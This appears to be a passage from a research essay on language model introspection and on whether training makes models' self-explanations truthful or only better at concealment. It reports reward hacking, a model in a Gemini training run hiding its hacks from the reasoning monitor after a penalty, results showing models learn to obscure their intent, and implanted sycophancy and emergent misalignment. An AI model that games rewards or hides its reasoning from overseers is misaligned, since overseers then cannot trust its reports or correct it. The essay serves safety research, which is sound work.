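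Detecting an injection may also just mean detecting that something is odd. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes trials in which the researchers changed nothing inside the network but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, the models couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated text from injections.

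Smaller open models may not report injections unless they are trained to. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* covers eight models and more than 78,000 measurements. Its main score is the probability that a model's answer ranks an altered run above an unaltered one. The models scored 0.5007, where guessing would give 0.5. But in the two models with carefully adjusted interventions, probes detected the alteration with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report alterations correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, on patterns it hadn't seen in training.

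In this case, training closed a gap between what a network contains and what the model reports. But the model learned to report only one kind of artificial disturbance, and the result doesn't imply that it could also describe how it adds numbers.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, got better results from models of similar size that had not been trained for the task, using a question that was easier to score. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked the model which position it was, if any. When there was an injection, three models named the right position in 44 to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for a random choice of position. When there was none, they correctly said so in 63 to 89% of trials. The researchers had chosen the concepts that the models located best, so these figures show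 what the models can do under favourable conditions.

Zou and colleagues also found some of the attention heads (units within an attention layer) that produce the reports. One group of heads influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers reset the first group to its state without an injection, the models mostly answered "none", even if the later heads still carried the location. When they redirected the later heads to another position, the models tended to name that position instead.

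These reports are clearly grounded, because the text was the same in every trial and the models couldn't have inferred the position from it. In reply to the objection about oddness, Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access under Lindsey's criteria, as long as the report isn't a direct translation of the change. As evidence, they cite the separation between the two groups of heads. Still, a burglar alarm can have a similar separation, with one circuit that sets off the bell and another that shows which door was opened. Its report of a break-in would be grounded, but it would have no other information about the house.

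An injection is also very easy to locate with a probe. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on versions of one model, OLMo 3 32B, from successive points in its early training. The model had to say which of nine sentences contained an injection. Before any training, when the weights were random, a probe was right 37.2% of the time. After 8.4 billion tokens, a probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was still at chance, 11.1%. By the end, the model had reached 89.6%.

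A strong injection evidently leaves a trace that almost any network would pass forward, but carrying a digit or making an estimate in an ordinary sum may not leave such an obvious one. Rubin and colleagues also cite work by Tang and colleagues in which models reported one signal accurately by relying on another that was correlated with it. Training on interventions, which separate the two signals, made the models rely less on the correlated one.

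### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives an example of training that made a problem harder to see. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For instance, a model asked to write a program may write one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

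The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't form part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage with the results:

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

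The solutions suggest that hacking increased during the run, although someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that it had more than halved.

The 61% fall is in how often certain terms appeared, not in how many hacks the model mentioned. Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and mentioned it in 89 of them. If hacking rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, the model would have hacked 126 tasks by the end and mentioned it in about 80. Mentioned hacks would then have fallen by only a tenth, while unmentioned ones would have quadrupled, from 11 to about 46. This estimate is rough because features associated with hacking aren't a count of hacks, but it suggests that when the model did mention a hack, it often did so more briefly or in milder words than before.

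Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The comparison involves only small runs, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a production model.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had reported a similar effect in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Reading a model's reasoning caught hacking very effectively, but when they penalised reasoning that revealed the hacking, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept hacking.

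How easily a model can do this may depend on how well it can control what it writes while it reasons. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very highly on a benchmark of this ability, but the benchmark didn't exist when Google released the model. Developers could therefore have had, without knowing it, a model that was unusually capable of leaving things out of its reasoning.

This accident and Plunkett and colleagues' training rewarded different things. A model can avoid a penalty for admitting a shortcut by not mentioning it. But if training requires the model to report that its weight for ceiling height is −60, it can't leave out the number, and a plausible guess won't work because the weights are random. Training that rewarded explanations of arithmetic for looking like the school method would teach a model to write "carry the 1" whether or not the network carried anything.

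### Consistency training on models with known faults

Requiring a model's outputs to agree seems safer than penalising what it reports, because withholding information doesn't by itself make outputs agree, though a fault can also produce consistent outputs. Africa and Mani tested this by implanting four kinds of fault in seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, producing 108 faulty models over repeated runs.

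The faults were reward hacking, reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' mistakes (sycophancy), and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, starts to behave badly more generally. The training meant to implant sycophancy taught models to confirm users' correct answers to problems about the greatest common divisor. The models were then tested on whether they would also confirm wrong answers, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

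The researchers applied seven kinds of consistency training to these models. In one, the model writes three answers and trains on the one it gave the highest probability. In another, it keeps an answer only if it gives the same one in a different format, such as step-by-step reasoning. In a third, it reviews its own draft and trains on the improved version. They measured how often each model misbehaved before and after training.

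The effect of consistency training depended on the fault. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, and two reduced emergent misalignment in 74 to 76%. For reliance on misleading patterns, the effects were close to neutral. Sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42% of runs, depending on the method, so every method made it worse more often than better. These figures count every run that improved, however small the improvement.

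Africa and Mani explain part of this with a result about choosing the best of several answers. Training on the chosen answers will tend to strengthen a fault if answers with higher scores are more likely to contain it, and weaken it if they are less likely to. Suppose a model confirms a user's mistake in half of its answers and picks the highest-scoring of three. If the answers that confirm the mistake always score higher, it will pick one unless all three are free of the fault:

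1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

If they always score lower, it will pick one only if all three contain the fault, which happens 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. If the score is unrelated to the fault, the figure stays at 50%.

In most experiments, however, the scores were only weakly related to the faults, so selection can't have caused most of the changes. Much of the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment also appeared when the models trained on their own answers without any selection. Those faults seem to have been so fragile that almost any further training would disturb them. Sycophancy was more stable, and selecting or revising answers helped strengthen it.

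The researchers implanted these faults and didn't study training that matches explanations to behaviour, but their results suggest a problem with such training. A model probably describes the school method of addition very consistently, because nearly every text about addition contains it. Training the model to describe its method the same way each time would then make its claim that it "carried the 1" more consistent without making it true.

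### Tests that tell repair from concealment

A better explanation after training should also work on tasks outside the training. It should beat a guess, and it should beat the predictions of another model that has seen the same evidence. Researchers should measure the behaviour it describes without relying on the explanation, and changing the relevant internal state should change the explanation. The studies differ in how many of these tests they apply:

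| | Plunkett and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Google | Africa and Mani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks | Passed, for one kind of choice | Passed, for new concepts and words | No result given | New problems, but no explanations |
| Guessing baseline | Passed for random weights | Passed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Another model's predictions | No fair comparison | An outsider could only guess | Not tested | Not tested |
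| Independent measure | Passed | Passed | Failed | Sycophancy usually failed |
| Intervention | Not tested | Passed | Not tested | Not tested |

In the row for independent measures, "failed" means that the training failed, not the study. Google's researchers could see the failure only because they examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

Plunkett and colleagues compared their models with others that had never seen the characters' choices. A fairer comparison would be with a model that read Macbeth's 50 choices and estimated his weights from them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that the weights can be estimated from behaviour, which is how the researchers measured them. If that model did as well, the reports could still be useful, but they would not be evidence of special access. Li and colleagues' models passed a test of this kind.

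Passing a test of explanations on unseen tasks doesn't show that training has closed the gap unless there is also an independent measure of how the model solved them, because concealment can carry over to new tasks as easily as honesty can. A model that has learned not to mention shortcuts in programming may also stop mentioning them in mathematics, and its reasoning would then appear equally free of shortcuts in both.

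The measure used to check an explanation must also be independent of the training. Šekrst and Geld make this point about natural language autoencoders, a method from Anthropic for turning a model's internal activity into English. One copy of the model describes a pattern of activity, and another copy tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. But a description can identify a pattern without being true of it, much as "the man with the martini" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water. A high reconstruction score therefore can't establish that the description is correct, so researchers need a separate check, such as an intervention.

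Studies of injected concepts report mixed results on the intervention test. Lindsey's models passed about a fifth of the time. Lederman and Mahowald's models passed the test for noticing an injection but mostly failed to name the injected concept, and the untrained models in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* failed altogether. In all of these experiments, the models had to report a disturbance that the researchers had introduced, not a step that the network takes by itself, such as the estimate of 92 when it adds 36 and 59.
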